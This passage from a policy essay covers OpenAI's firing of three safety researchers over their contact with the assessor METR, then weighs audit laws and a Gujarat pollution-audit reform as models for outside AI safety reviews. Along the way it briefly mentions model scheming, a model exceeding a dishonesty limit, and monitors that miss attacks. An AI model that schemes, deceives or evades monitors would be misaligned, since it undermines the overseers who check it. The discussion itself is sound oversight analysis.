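All three had worked closely with outsiders or on safety cases. Tomek Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni, who led the 2024 paper on scheming, had been a founding member of Apollo before joining OpenAI. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's safety case programme. They gave their account in posts on X and in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

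Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). He believed he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he denied sharing any intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext.

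OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders wrote that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, which employees did every day. They also said the company agreed with the letter about preserving the ability to monitor models and remained committed to outside assessors.

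The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private, which is a normal policy but prevents anyone from checking its claim. The former employees may not know everything the investigation found. thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the matter believed the researchers, but few of those outsiders can have seen the evidence.

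The dismissals could make reviews worse whichever account is true. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and no longer knew what was allowed. Employees have an obvious reason to avoid assessors if OpenAI punished legitimate cooperation, and even if it punished a real breach, those who don't know what the breach was may avoid assessors to be safe. The list of approved interviewees might help, because employees on it have permission to talk. OpenAI could help more by publishing clear rules on what its staff may tell assessors.

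Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but five weeks later OpenAI named METR as one of four assessors. During his last week, Balesni had watched outside assessors negotiate over small improvements in access. He, Wang and Korbak still saw the final terms as a retreat from what Altman had promised.

### What the law adds

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to these reviews voluntarily and can decline to renew them. A legal duty to undergo review would remove that option, but it would correct the choice of argument only if auditors had the power to question that choice.

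Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which would prevent a developer from skipping outside review when it expected a bad result. But if the auditor only has to check whether a developer followed its own framework, the developer still chooses the argument. Such an auditor would have caught xAI exceeding its own limit on dishonesty, but would have had no reason to question the limit or the test behind it. Compliance audits can also reward vague promises, because it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise only to use its judgement.

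The California bill SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have received some protection against lawsuits. This approach could be stronger than a compliance audit because a certifying body with its own standards could reject a developer's choice of argument. But developers could choose their certifier and would have a reason to pick a lenient one, as plants in Gujarat apparently did with their auditors.

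The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report misconduct. This might deter outright fraud. However, Gujarat's regulator already certified auditors and could strike them off, and its experience suggests that registration does little while the client still hires and pays the auditor. Registration also doesn't give auditors any right to question what a developer left out.

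OpenAI said it had agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls" under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, as quoted in IT Pro. An auditor of those controls can help check a control argument by finding that a filter leaks or that a monitor misses attacks. But a developer could keep this commitment without letting anyone question a claim that its model is incapable of some other harm. The EU Code limits the developer's discretion more directly, because its four mandatory risks apply whether or not a company's framework mentions them.

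### Could AI regulators copy the Gujarat reform?

A government could charge developers a levy, pay reviewers from it and assign the reviewers itself. The main obstacle is the small number of qualified reviewers. The Gujarat study had more than 30 active audit firms each year, all certified by the regulator for the same work. Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce have different skills, so random assignment might send a team that studies model internals to review a bioweapons threat model. A regulator could instead match reviewers to the subject and rotate them among companies.

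Surprise checks would also be useful. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests, without the first team or the developer knowing in advance which ones. Paying reviewers for accuracy would be much harder. In Gujarat, two competent people who measured the same chimney within a few days should have got similar readings, but two competent teams can honestly disagree about whether a model would scheme. A payment rule that punished disagreement would encourage both teams to give the conventional answer.

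The scope of a review would need its own rule, because the Gujarat auditors never had to decide which pollutants mattered. The regulator could let reviewers name a harm the developer left out, or a threat model it drew too narrowly, and require the developer to answer in public. Reviewers could also choose some of the tests. A developer might reasonably complain that this would allow endless objections, so the regulator could limit each review to a few challenges and require reasons for each.

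The regulator would then have to act on the findings, as Gujarat's did. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants that submitted audits, and it kept the harshest penalties for those far above the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to lose from an honest audit, and they reduced their emissions the most. OpenAI's assessors can publish criticism and take it to a board committee, but they cannot delay a release.
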